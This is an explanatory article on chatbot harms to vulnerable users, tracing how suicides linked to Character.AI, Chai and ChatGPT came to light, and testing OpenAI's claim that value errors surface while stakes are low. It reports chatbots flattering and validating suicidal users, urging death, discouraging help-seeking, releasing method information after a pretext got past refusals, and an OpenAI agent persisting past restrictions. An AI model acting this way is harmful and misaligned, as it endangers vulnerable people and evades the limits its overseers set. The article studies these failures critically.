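# Chatbot harms to vulnerable users that came to light only after deaths and lawsuits

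## What does it mean to say that an AI's value errors show themselves at low stakes?

When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, releases new systems, it relies on the claim that faults in an AI system come to light early, while the damage is small enough to learn from. Chatbot harms to vulnerable users bear on that claim. Families have linked chatbots to suicides, many of them of teenagers, and to delusions that the chatbot confirmed or elaborated. Some cases involve companion chatbots, which companies such as Character.AI sell as characters, friends or partners to talk to. Others involve assistant chatbots such as ChatGPT, general-purpose tools that some users also confide in. Relatives, journalists and lawyers brought most of the known cases to public notice, often months after the harm.

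Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this claim at the TED conference on 11 April 2025. He said that developers learn to build safe systems by deploying them to the world and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low" (transcript published by The Singju Post). Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT for months, died by suicide the same day. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), pointed this out to a US Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*.

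The dates alone don't prove anything. Altman was answering Chris Anderson, the head of TED, who had objected that a good safety record is weak evidence about a technology whose power grows exponentially. Altman agreed that the stakes would rise, so by "relatively low" he meant low for the chatbots of 2025 compared with the stronger systems to come. Just before, he had listed the big risks as bioterrorism, attacks on computer systems, and models that improve themselves until people lose control of them. He treated disinformation and objectionable statements as lesser risks. He included users' attachment to chatbots in neither list, though in the same conversation he looked forward to ChatGPT getting to know people over a lifetime and becoming a "companion". He said 500 million people were using it every week.

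### How a chatbot comes by its dispositions

Engineers build the language model behind a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a vast amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to better predict each next word or word fragment. The resulting model can continue almost any text, from a counselling leaflet to a cruel forum thread, but has no consistent way of treating the user. The choice of text matters even at this stage. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company filtered toxic material out of the training data for the early model GPT-3 less aggressively than it might have, because it initially saw the model as an internal research artifact.

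Next comes training on human ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same message and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started with. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also describes building explicit policies into training, including the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It concedes that nobody can write down all human values as rules, and that models can exploit the imperfections of human feedback.

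A chatbot's values come from whatever the scores and rules happened to reinforce, rather than from an engineer typing them in, so they can turn out slightly wrong without anyone intending it. Suppose that 55 times in 100, raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user, other things being equal. The scoring model fits this with a bonus of about 0.2 for agreement. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has a weight of 0.1, training that runs to its optimum multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.2/0.1), or about seven. Where the original model would have agreed half the time, the finished chatbot agrees nearly nine times in ten. These figures are invented and real training is messier, but a preference too slight for any single rater to notice can become a habit this way.

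Researchers call that habit sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It is an example of a value error, a fault in what an AI system is disposed to aim at or favour rather than in its skill or knowledge. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle lacks knowledge, but one that praises a business plan despite having all the information needed to see that the plan will fail has been trained to favour the wrong thing. Sycophancy does most people little harm. A vulnerable user is someone whose age, illness, isolation or crisis makes an ordinary chatbot fault unusually dangerous. If such a user tells the chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him, the same tendency to agree does a different kind of harm.

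Developers also add safeguards around the model, including classifiers, which automatically score messages for a feature such as self-harm content. The company decides which score triggers a blocked answer, a helpline notice or human review. A low threshold swamps reviewers with false alarms, while a high one misses real cases. By 2022 OpenAI had classifiers for self-harm, violence, harassment and several other categories, and also used them to filter its pretraining text. It warned at the time that classifying single outputs reliably was difficult, and that measuring their social impact at scale was harder still. A self-harm classifier can also miss flattery, because it detects a particular topic and flattery can occur in a conversation about anything.

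### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems to the public and using the lessons of each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's fullest argument for it is *How we think about safety and alignment*, which appeared a few weeks before Altman's TED appearance. On 7 March, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) described the document as recent.

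The argument depends on whether AI progresses suddenly or gradually. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive suddenly. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating the weak systems of the day with disproportionate caution, and OpenAI gives this as the reason it held back its GPT-2 model in 2019. It now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this "continuous" view, developers can best prepare for the next system by learning from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

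OpenAI's experience supported the theory. When it opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it prepared for political disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of generated texts because it expected long misleading articles, then learned from a pilot study that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking. It is hard to see how a laboratory test would have revealed these things. But the 2022 version of the argument called for learning as much as possible at small scale before launching more widely, and GPT-3 began as a private trial. Nolan noted that the 2025 statement did not mention staged deployment, the practice of releasing a model to a small group and assessing the results before releasing it to a larger one.

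OpenAI attached caveats to its position. It says it is cautious about assuming "alignment by default", the hope that current training methods will produce well-behaved systems without special effort, because lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also says it is best to act before risks fully materialise, and that it tries to develop remedies for dangers that are not yet causing harm, for instance by studying models in secure settings. It might release some future systems only to trusted users, or not at all. OpenAI therefore does not propose to rely on the public alone to detect faults. Its definition of misaligned AI covers the cases at issue here, since it includes systems that influence people to take actions they would otherwise not take.

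The company has kept to this position. Altman said in November 2026 that confronting reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *New York Times*. Katz's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (2026) reports that he also called for "more caution, not less caution" at the same event.

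In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi raised an early objection to iterative deployment, while agreeing that releasing the models of the time, with proper precautions, did more good than harm. The objection was to waiting for visible effects before responding. Because AI capabilities grow exponentially, thezvi argued, a developer who won't risk responding too early will respond too late. Safety methods may also stop working just when failures become far more dangerous. On this view, iterative deployment is worthwhile only if the developer also uses it to learn when to stop. Although thezvi had catastrophes in mind, the point about timing also applies to smaller harms, because if developers wait for visible damage before acting, someone has to be harmed first.

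### Four premises and two meanings of "low stakes"

When applied to value errors, OpenAI's argument depends on the claim that, as AI systems gradually improve, these errors become apparent and developers can correct them while the harm is still small. This can be called the low-stakes discovery claim. It depends on four premises, though OpenAI does not list them.

1. The error shows in the system's behaviour while the stakes are low.
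2. Someone able to correct it notices.
3. They notice before the error has done grave or irreversible harm.
4. They make the correction, and it holds.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, every user may notice an error that no engineer hears about, or engineers may know all about an error but have no lasting fix.

"Low stakes" can mean two things. The stakes are low for a person who can lose only a little, such as an evening's work or some pride. They are low for society when it can recover from the harm and remove the cause, however terrible the outcome was for those who suffered it. A user's death is a total loss for that user, but it can still count as low stakes for society because people can learn from it.

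OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* acknowledges risks ranging from harm to one person to the irrecoverable loss of human thriving. Its formal commitments on catastrophic risk concern the more severe end of that range. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "systemic" risks, a term it takes from European Union law and extends to the catastrophic risks named in a Californian statute. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Deaths of individual users after separate conversations would probably never meet that threshold, however many there were, unless a regulator treated the release of the faulty model as the incident.

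Altman has openly defended the social reading. In October 2026 he told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, but not the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was closer to the personal reading when he told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". Both men could be right, because they are measuring different things. The social reading is easier to defend, but it is less comforting than an ordinary listener is likely to assume on hearing that the stakes are low.

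### What would count as evidence

Mild instances of the same disposition in everyday use would support the premise that errors show early. A chatbot that praises weak essays and foolish purchases is showing, when little is at stake, the tendency that could later lead it to confirm a delusion. An error that appears only where a person already has much to lose, for example after weeks of daily conversation, or only with users in crisis, would count against the premise. Large jumps between models weaken it too. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would always fit that description.

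OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works unattended for long periods. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often persisted, at times in ways its instructions ruled out, and the company's existing tests had not captured the behaviour. Limited use by staff exposed it while the stakes were low, as the low-stakes discovery claim predicts. But watching the earlier models would have given little warning, because they stopped in the same situation.

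People who can correct an error in the model will notice it only if information about the harm reaches them. Test results, monitoring records or user reports that reached the developer before outsiders raised the alarm would support the premise. A first warning from a bereaved family or a reporter counts against it, as does a long discovery lag, the time between a harm and when the public or someone able to correct its cause learns of it. Sycophancy is hard to detect through user reports because few people complain that a chatbot agreed with them, and training on users' approval rewards it. A company can also mistake a lack of known harm for a lack of harm. Altman explained at TED that OpenAI had relaxed the limits on its image generator partly because it "couldn't point to real world harm", an inference that is only as reliable as the company's means of finding harm. OpenAI had itself asked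 in 2022 what kinds of safety incident it might still be failing to detect.

Given the dates, timing is in principle the easiest thing to check, by establishing when the first grave harm occurred and what the developer knew by then. A documented warning before the first death would support the premise that errors are discovered in time. A death before any warning would count against the premise if "low stakes" means low stakes for the individual, though the premise could survive if it means low stakes for society.

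This premise is hard to meet for a product as popular as ChatGPT. If an error gravely harms one user in a million, a trial with 10,000 people has about a one per cent chance of including such a case, whereas a release to 500 million people produces about 500. Small trials can therefore catch the error only through its milder and more common signs, and only if somebody recognises what those signs could lead to. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained in March 2025 that the company's statement seemed to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted on a concern. Under such a rule, harm accumulates between the first suspicion and the first remedy. Fast development may shorten the time available to respond. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published by MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction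 from AI, observes that "continuous" progress follows a predictable trend but can still be extremely fast.

Known cases are also a skewed sample, because a death followed by a lawsuit leaves far more public evidence than a fault that engineers find and fix before it hurts anyone. Court records can establish that discovery came too late in particular cases, but not how often it came in time. Measuring that would require the developers' own records of what they caught.

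An announcement is weaker evidence of correction than a measured change in the released system, under the conditions in which the harm arose, that persists in later models. OpenAI offered something of this kind in 2026. It paused staff access to the long-running model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and replayed a small set of the earlier tasks with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, the ones they missed were of low severity, and several weeks of renewed use brought no serious circumvention. That is a respectable result over a short period. It was achieved in what thezvi calls closed iterative deployment, where the developer has much better options if something goes wrong. OpenAI could inspect its employees' sessions and shut the model off. It is harder to monitor or withdraw a chatbot used by half a billion people, many of whom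 talk to it in private about their troubles.

A fault that returns in a later model would be evidence against a lasting correction. So would a safeguard that works in a brief test but fails in a long conversation, or a company's decision to restore the old behaviour because customers miss it. A remedy can also target the wrong cause, as the caps on text length did.

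## How did the deaths linked to companion chatbots come to light?

The earliest of the well-known cases, in Belgium in 2023, became public through a television interview. Mieke De Ketelaere, a Belgian AI expert, discussed ChatGPT on the programme *Terzake* and called for large technology companies to be more accountable. A man who heard her sent an email about his son-in-law, a father of two in his thirties who had killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot. De Ketelaere met the family and put them in touch with a newspaper. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) told their story in late March, using the pseudonyms Claire for the widow and Pierre for her husband to protect their children.

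Pierre, a health researcher, had grown desperate about climate change over two years and had come to believe that only technology could solve it. He told his wife about Eliza, a chatbot on the Chai app, but at first she paid little attention. After his death, the family found the conversations on his computer and phone. La Libre's reporters read them and found that Eliza almost always agreed with his reasoning and never contradicted him. When he worried about what would happen to his wife and children, it answered that they were dead. The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023) recounts that he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity, and that it encouraged him by promising that the two of them would live together in paradise.

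That much agreement is sycophancy, and it was visible well before Pierre's death. But only Pierre was reading the chats, and he had come to depend on the replies. He also told the chatbot that he had been suicidal before. Chai Research, which developed Eliza, was in a better position than his wife, Claire, to see such messages, because he was sending them to its service. La Libre's account mentions no alert or intervention by the company. Doctors were not much better placed than Claire to notice the problem. She had taken Pierre to an emergency department a year earlier, before he had used the app, and the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep or treat him.

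Claire would not say exactly when her husband died, but she spoke to the newspaper only a few weeks after his death, so the case came to light quickly. She spoke partly to keep the same thing from happening to other people. The Brussels Times reported that Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, talked with the family. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* quotes him calling the case "a grave precedent". Neither the conversation nor the statement required Chai, or anyone else, to change a product. The Brussels Times also identified the model behind Eliza as GPT-J, an open-source system that other companies could build on too.

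### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, about two and a half weeks after La Libre's article. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. On 22 October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that runs the app, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The public therefore learned of the case almost eight months after his death.

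A detailed account of the conversations appears in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order that summarises Garcia's complaint. The judge had to assume at that stage that the complaint was true, so these are allegations rather than findings. (The order prints the year of death as 2025, an evident slip, since it has his parents confiscating his phone five days earlier, in February 2024.)

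Sewell talked mostly to characters modelled on figures from *Game of Thrones*. One, based on Daenerys Targaryen, asked him to stay faithful to her and ignore the romantic interest of other women. Another engaged him in sexual role-play. He also used a character presented as a licensed therapist. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character, and he told it the world was cruel and he was meaningless in it. In their last exchange, he promised to "come home" to it, and it asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he came right away, it urged him to.

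His parents saw him withdraw to his bedroom, leave the school basketball team and do worse in class, but they did not know the cause. They took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. Nobody had told the therapist about Character.AI, so the therapist blamed social media. The complaint says his parents did not understand what the app was until after he died.

The company had the conversations but knew nothing of the basketball team or the therapist. The complaint alleges that it collected large amounts of his personal data and used them to hold his attention and improve its models. Garcia (2025), in written testimony to the US Senate, described the product's memory as capturing "a psychiatric profile of our kids". This does not show whether any employee looked at her son's messages. The last exchange reads as a love scene on its own, and an employee would have needed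 the earlier messages to see what "home" might mean. The complaint also alleges that the app had no way to report a problem and did not check users' ages. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

The complaint describes one much earlier warning. In 2021 Shazeer and De Freitas, then engineers at Google, wanted to release a chatbot model called LaMDA, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text, as though a person had written it. If the complaint is accurate, researchers had identified something close to the hazard more than a year before Sewell opened the app, without anyone having been hurt. Shazeer and De Freitas left Google that November and launched Character.AI about a year later.

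After Garcia sued, reporters easily found faults from outside the company. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that Futurism, a technology news site, soon found many characters on the platform devoted to suicide. Their profiles often advertised skill in prevention, but the characters drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. One responded as if offended when a reporter proposed seeking human help, and discouraged the reporter from contacting a crisis line. This is better evidence than the complaint of how easily faults could be discovered, because it doesn't depend on interpreting one boy's messages. Anyone who had searched the platform for such characters, including the company's staff, could probably have found this fault with little effort, but the reporters looked only after a death gave them a reason to.

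### The cases that followed the first lawsuit

Garcia's suit prompted a wave of others, as Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A mother in Texas sued Character Technologies in December 2024. She testified anonymously, as Jane Doe, at the Senate hearing in September 2025 where Garcia and Matthew Raine also spoke. O'Brien (2025), in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*, reports that she wept describing how her son's behaviour had changed after long conversations with the company's chatbots. By then he was in a residential treatment centre. His case came to light while he was alive, but well after the harm had become serious. Character Technologies responded to the hearing by offering the families its condolences.

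The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, sued in September 2025. Her death is usually dated to November 2023, but Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, referred to the 2025 suicide of a 13-year-old Colorado girl in a statement quoted in LegalReader's *Kentucky Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI* (2026). He may have confused the year of the death with that of the lawsuit. If the earlier date is right, she died more than three months before Setzer, while he was still using the app, and the public learned of it about 22 months later. Prompt discovery of her death could then have come in time to help him. If Coleman's date is right, the company already had Garcia's complaint when she died.

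Regulators, like the public, learned of the danger through lawsuits. Several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 lawsuit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, did not write to Character, OpenAI, Google and three other companies until September 2025, a week before the Senate hearing.

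### What the court decided in May 2025

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case. It argued that its chatbots' output was speech that users had a First Amendment right to receive. It also argued that the app was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply, and that it had no special relationship with Sewell that would oblige it to protect him. The defendants also objected that Garcia had not claimed that she regularly monitored her son's use of technology or read warnings. On a motion to dismiss, a court decides whether the complaint, if true, would describe a legal wrong, so the company did not need to confirm or deny what its characters had written. In a statement reproduced by Middle Tennessee State University, the company said it cared deeply about users' safety and aimed to provide a space that was "engaging and safe".

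On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including those for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused Garcia emotional distress, because Florida law requires outrageous conduct, typically involving physical contact, and the conduct was directed at Sewell while his mother was absent.

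Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from the app's design rather than from the ideas expressed in it. American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected product liability claims over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* on that ground. Conway relied instead on cases about apps, including one in which a Florida court let a man struck by a Lyft driver sue over the design of the driver's app. Her examples of Character.AI's design included the lack of age checks and reporting tools, and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stammering and appearing to type. In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

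Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", a narrower ruling than some headlines suggested, since it left the company free to argue the point again. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But the defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM", or large language model, count as speech. Conway also cited a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a platform that leaves its moderation to an AI is still making an expressive choice.

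The product ruling applies more easily to the design around the model than to the model's own dispositions. A jury could have found the app defective for lacking an age check without deciding whether the model had a value error. The order mattered to the question of what the company knew mainly because it let the case proceed to discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Conway also kept Google in the case because she found it plausible, if the allegations were true, that Google had supplied part of the technology and had known from its own research that the product was defective. She gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether the Florida court had power over the two founders.

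### Settlement

No jury heard that evidence. Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, according to the Reuters report *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026).

When a lawsuit settles, the parties ask the court to dismiss it, the lawyers stop demanding documents and nobody testifies at a trial. Material already handed over often stays confidential. A family has good reasons to settle, because it avoids years of litigation and a public argument over its child's private messages. But the settlement terms and most of Character Technologies' internal records remain closed, and no court has established what the company's staff knew before 28 February 2024. The available evidence is consistent with anything from staff knowing nothing to someone ignoring a warning.

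### What Kentucky's complaint added

A state can pursue a company without depending on any one family. Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. Coleman wants civil penalties and a court order to stop the company deploying technology he considers dangerous, according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. The suit, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, does not name Google as a defendant.

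Many specific allegations were blacked out in the public version of the complaint until 7 October 2026, when Coleman filed the full text. Horwitz describes several conversations that Kentucky dates to 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy about their appearance and recommended a dangerous way to lose weight. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. Kentucky says at least some of the users were children.

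It isn't clear how these conversations came about. If investigators posing as teenagers produced them, the replies would still be evidence of how the chatbots behaved, but no user would have been harmed in them. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not. Only one reporter made that attempt, after the company had restricted open-ended chat for minors and added crisis tools, so it is weak evidence of how the platform behaved in 2025.

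The most telling evidence is an email that a user sent to Character.AI's help centre in March 2025. The user wrote that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as a child with a mental illness and told them to kill themselves. If genuine, the email shows that a plain report of a grave failure reached the company without a lawyer or a journalist. It does not prove that any manager knew, because a help centre receives a great many messages. The email supports the idea that users can alert a developer to an error, but not that they do so before anyone dies, because it was sent five months after Garcia sued.

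The complaint also addresses what the company knew about its audience. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises a later court filing by the states, which draws on Kentucky's figures. Character.AI's own records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025. Over 2.1 million of them, about one in ten, had a declared age under 18, and that doesn't include any children who gave a false birth date to appear older. The company could therefore see that it was offering artificial friends and lovers to very large numbers of children, even if it missed what was happening in particular conversations.

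Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the full complaint, though it has said that it prioritises users' safety. In January it had promised to keep defending its technology and its "commitment to user safety", according to WKMS (2026), a Kentucky public radio station. A Google spokesman told Reuters that Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Conway had allowed Garcia to argue that it had, but because of the settlement, no jury will decide the question in her case.

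### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Coleman filed the full complaint. Litigation was evidently one of several causes. The company had already been preparing to sell assets for some time, and the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) refers to an agreement with Disney dated 18 September. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the debts at more than $50 million and reports that the company blamed high development costs. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company also cited "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Its chief executive spoke of legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

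The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. In such a sale, the buyer takes the business without most of the seller's liabilities, and people with claims against the seller must seek payment from the proceeds. The winning bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. A judge is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December 2026.

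The sale also determines who will hold the conversations. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer receives adult users' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. This protects children's privacy but leaves the records most relevant to these cases with a company that will have sold most of its business. Forty attorneys general had told the court on 14 October that any sale must address child safety and privacy. They warned that the company had probably classified many children as adults, in which case some children's conversations will go to the buyer. They also pointed out that the limits on minors' chats are voluntary, so a new owner could remove them. Their talks with the company had ended without agreement before it filed for bankruptcy.

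## How did the suicides linked to ChatGPT come to light?

Adam Raine's parents thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. They had not known that he was suicidal, and after he died on 11 April 2025, they weren't sure at first that he had meant to die. About a week later they got into his phone, looking for bullying in his text messages or trouble on social media. They found months of conversations in which he had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and it had kept responding. His father, Matthew Raine, told senators that they had found out only by chance.

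He and his wife, Maria, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. The *New York Times* and NBC News first reported the suit, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. The public learned of the case four and a half months after Adam's death. His parents sought damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages and give parents some control over how their children use ChatGPT.

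The family's lawyers, Jay Edelson, Meetali Jain and colleagues, quote many of the messages in their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). They naturally chose messages that helped their case. OpenAI says the excerpts are selective and need more context, so the account below is the family's.

### From homework to confiding

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for help with geometry, chemistry, Spanish grammar and the Hundred Years' War. He asked it which degree a future doctor should take, and in October he used it to learn California's driving rules. Its answers included praise for his curiosity and offers to continue the discussion.

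Late that autumn he asked ChatGPT why he felt lonely and anxious but not sad, and mentioned that his dog and grandmother had died. He wrote that life seemed meaningless, but also that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives turned out. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and the philosophy of the absurd, and asked him what still mattered to him. Most of these replies look kind on their own, but his lawyers object that none suggested he see a professional.

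In December Adam told ChatGPT that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. It answered that many anxious people take comfort in such thoughts. In January the conversations turned to methods. According to the complaint, ChatGPT supplied information about them, sometimes with a crisis line attached, and when it withheld it, Adam could get it to continue by giving an innocent reason for asking. The lawyers say ChatGPT had suggested this excuse. By March he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past two in the morning. Between 22 March and 4 April he told it about four suicide attempts and sent photographs of his injuries.

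Researchers use the term emotional reliance for attachment to a chatbot that displaces the user's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the side of him he chose to show, whereas it had seen everything. After one suicide attempt, he leaned towards his mother, hoping she would notice an injury, but she said nothing. ChatGPT's reply dwelt on her failure to see it. Three days later, after he had a difficult talk with her, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that somebody would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it there.

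Adam was trying to be discovered. If the excerpts are fair, ChatGPT's replies discouraged the steps that would most likely have alerted his family while he was alive, which helps explain why nobody outside found out sooner. Chatbot flattery usually goes unreported too, but this kind of fault also makes reporting less likely, because the person best placed to raise the alarm has come to treat the chatbot as the one who understands him.

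### What OpenAI's systems registered

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for self-harm, violence and sexual content. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next, also held a note that Adam was 16 and considered ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".

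A score of 90 per cent expresses the classifier's confidence that a message contains self-harm content, not the chance that someone will die. A message can contain such content without its sender being in danger. Missing a sender who is in danger is a worse error, and this seems to have happened with the last photograph Adam sent. It showed his preparations, and he sent it hours before his mother found him. It scored zero for self-harm, probably because the classifier assessed it without the months of conversation that made its meaning clear.

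The source of the figures is also uncertain. The lawyers wrote the complaint before they could compel OpenAI to hand over documents, and they attribute the score of zero to the company's Moderation API, a service that lets outside developers run OpenAI's classifiers on their own material. The lawyers may have run Adam's chats through it after his death. In that case the figures would show what OpenAI's classifiers could detect, but they would not prove the complaint's claim that the live version of ChatGPT logged the same scores at the time.

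ChatGPT's own replies are firmer evidence that the danger was recognisable without a separate classifier, because they are in the transcript. On 10 March Adam asked whether it would consider him suicidal, and it classed what he described as suicidal ideation. When he said more, it called this active suicidal ideation. But ChatGPT could give this correct description only to Adam, the one person who already knew, because it had no means of telephoning a parent.

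### The gap between a signal and a response

Software can flag a message without anyone at the company knowing. For a person to respond, OpenAI had to send the flagged messages to an employee who had someone to contact and the authority to do so. According to Matthew Raine, OpenAI did not alert parents, the authorities or regulators in such cases. Whether any employee read Adam's messages while he was alive is unknown.

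The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have closed this gap and chose not to. They point out that it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports, and contend that it could have stopped the dangerous conversations in the same way. Contacting outsiders about a user is a harder decision than blocking copyrighted material. On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a statement on how its safeguards could fall short. According to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the statement conceded that the classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of a message. OpenAI also said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That is a serious reason, since people may stop confiding in a chatbot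 that reports them, and a police visit can itself be dangerous for someone in crisis. It is a weaker reason for not having an employee review the conversations, especially when the user is a child at home with their parents.

The number of users also makes review difficult. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users (an invented rate) sent a message scoring above 90 per cent, OpenAI would have had 50,000 people to review every week, most of them probably in no immediate danger. But there must be far fewer users who, like Adam, give their age as 16, send 20 flagged messages in a week and describe repeated attempts. A rule that added up each person's flags would have put him near the top of the list.

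Even a perfect alert would have done only half of what the low-stakes discovery claim requires. The flags concerned Adam's state of mind, so an employee who acted on them might have saved him and still learned nothing about what was wrong with ChatGPT. To find a value error, somebody had to read the chatbot's messages and ask why it kept answering as it did. The lawyers count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam made. Unlike the flags, this count measures ChatGPT's behavior, though crudely, because it also includes any message urging someone to call a suicide helpline.

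Altman acknowledged in September 2025 that many more such conversations were probably taking place. According to Matthew Raine, Altman estimated that 1,500 people a week might be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. Raine told the senators that OpenAI knew who these people were. The estimate doesn't establish that, but flags like Adam's would have let the company identify some of them.

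Employees can also notice a warning sign without the company acting on it. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, victims and their families sued OpenAI over the attacker's violent conversations with ChatGPT. The newer suits allege that the company's safety team recommended referring the account to the authorities, but officials responsible for public relations overruled it, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this account. If the allegation is true, better detection would not have helped, because the safety team had already found the account and more senior officials rejected its recommendation.

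### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy and said a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Carrier Management (2025), the company's lawyers counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or to people he trusted. They also cited his statements to the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that he had also written that he repeatedly asked people around him for help and that they ignored him.

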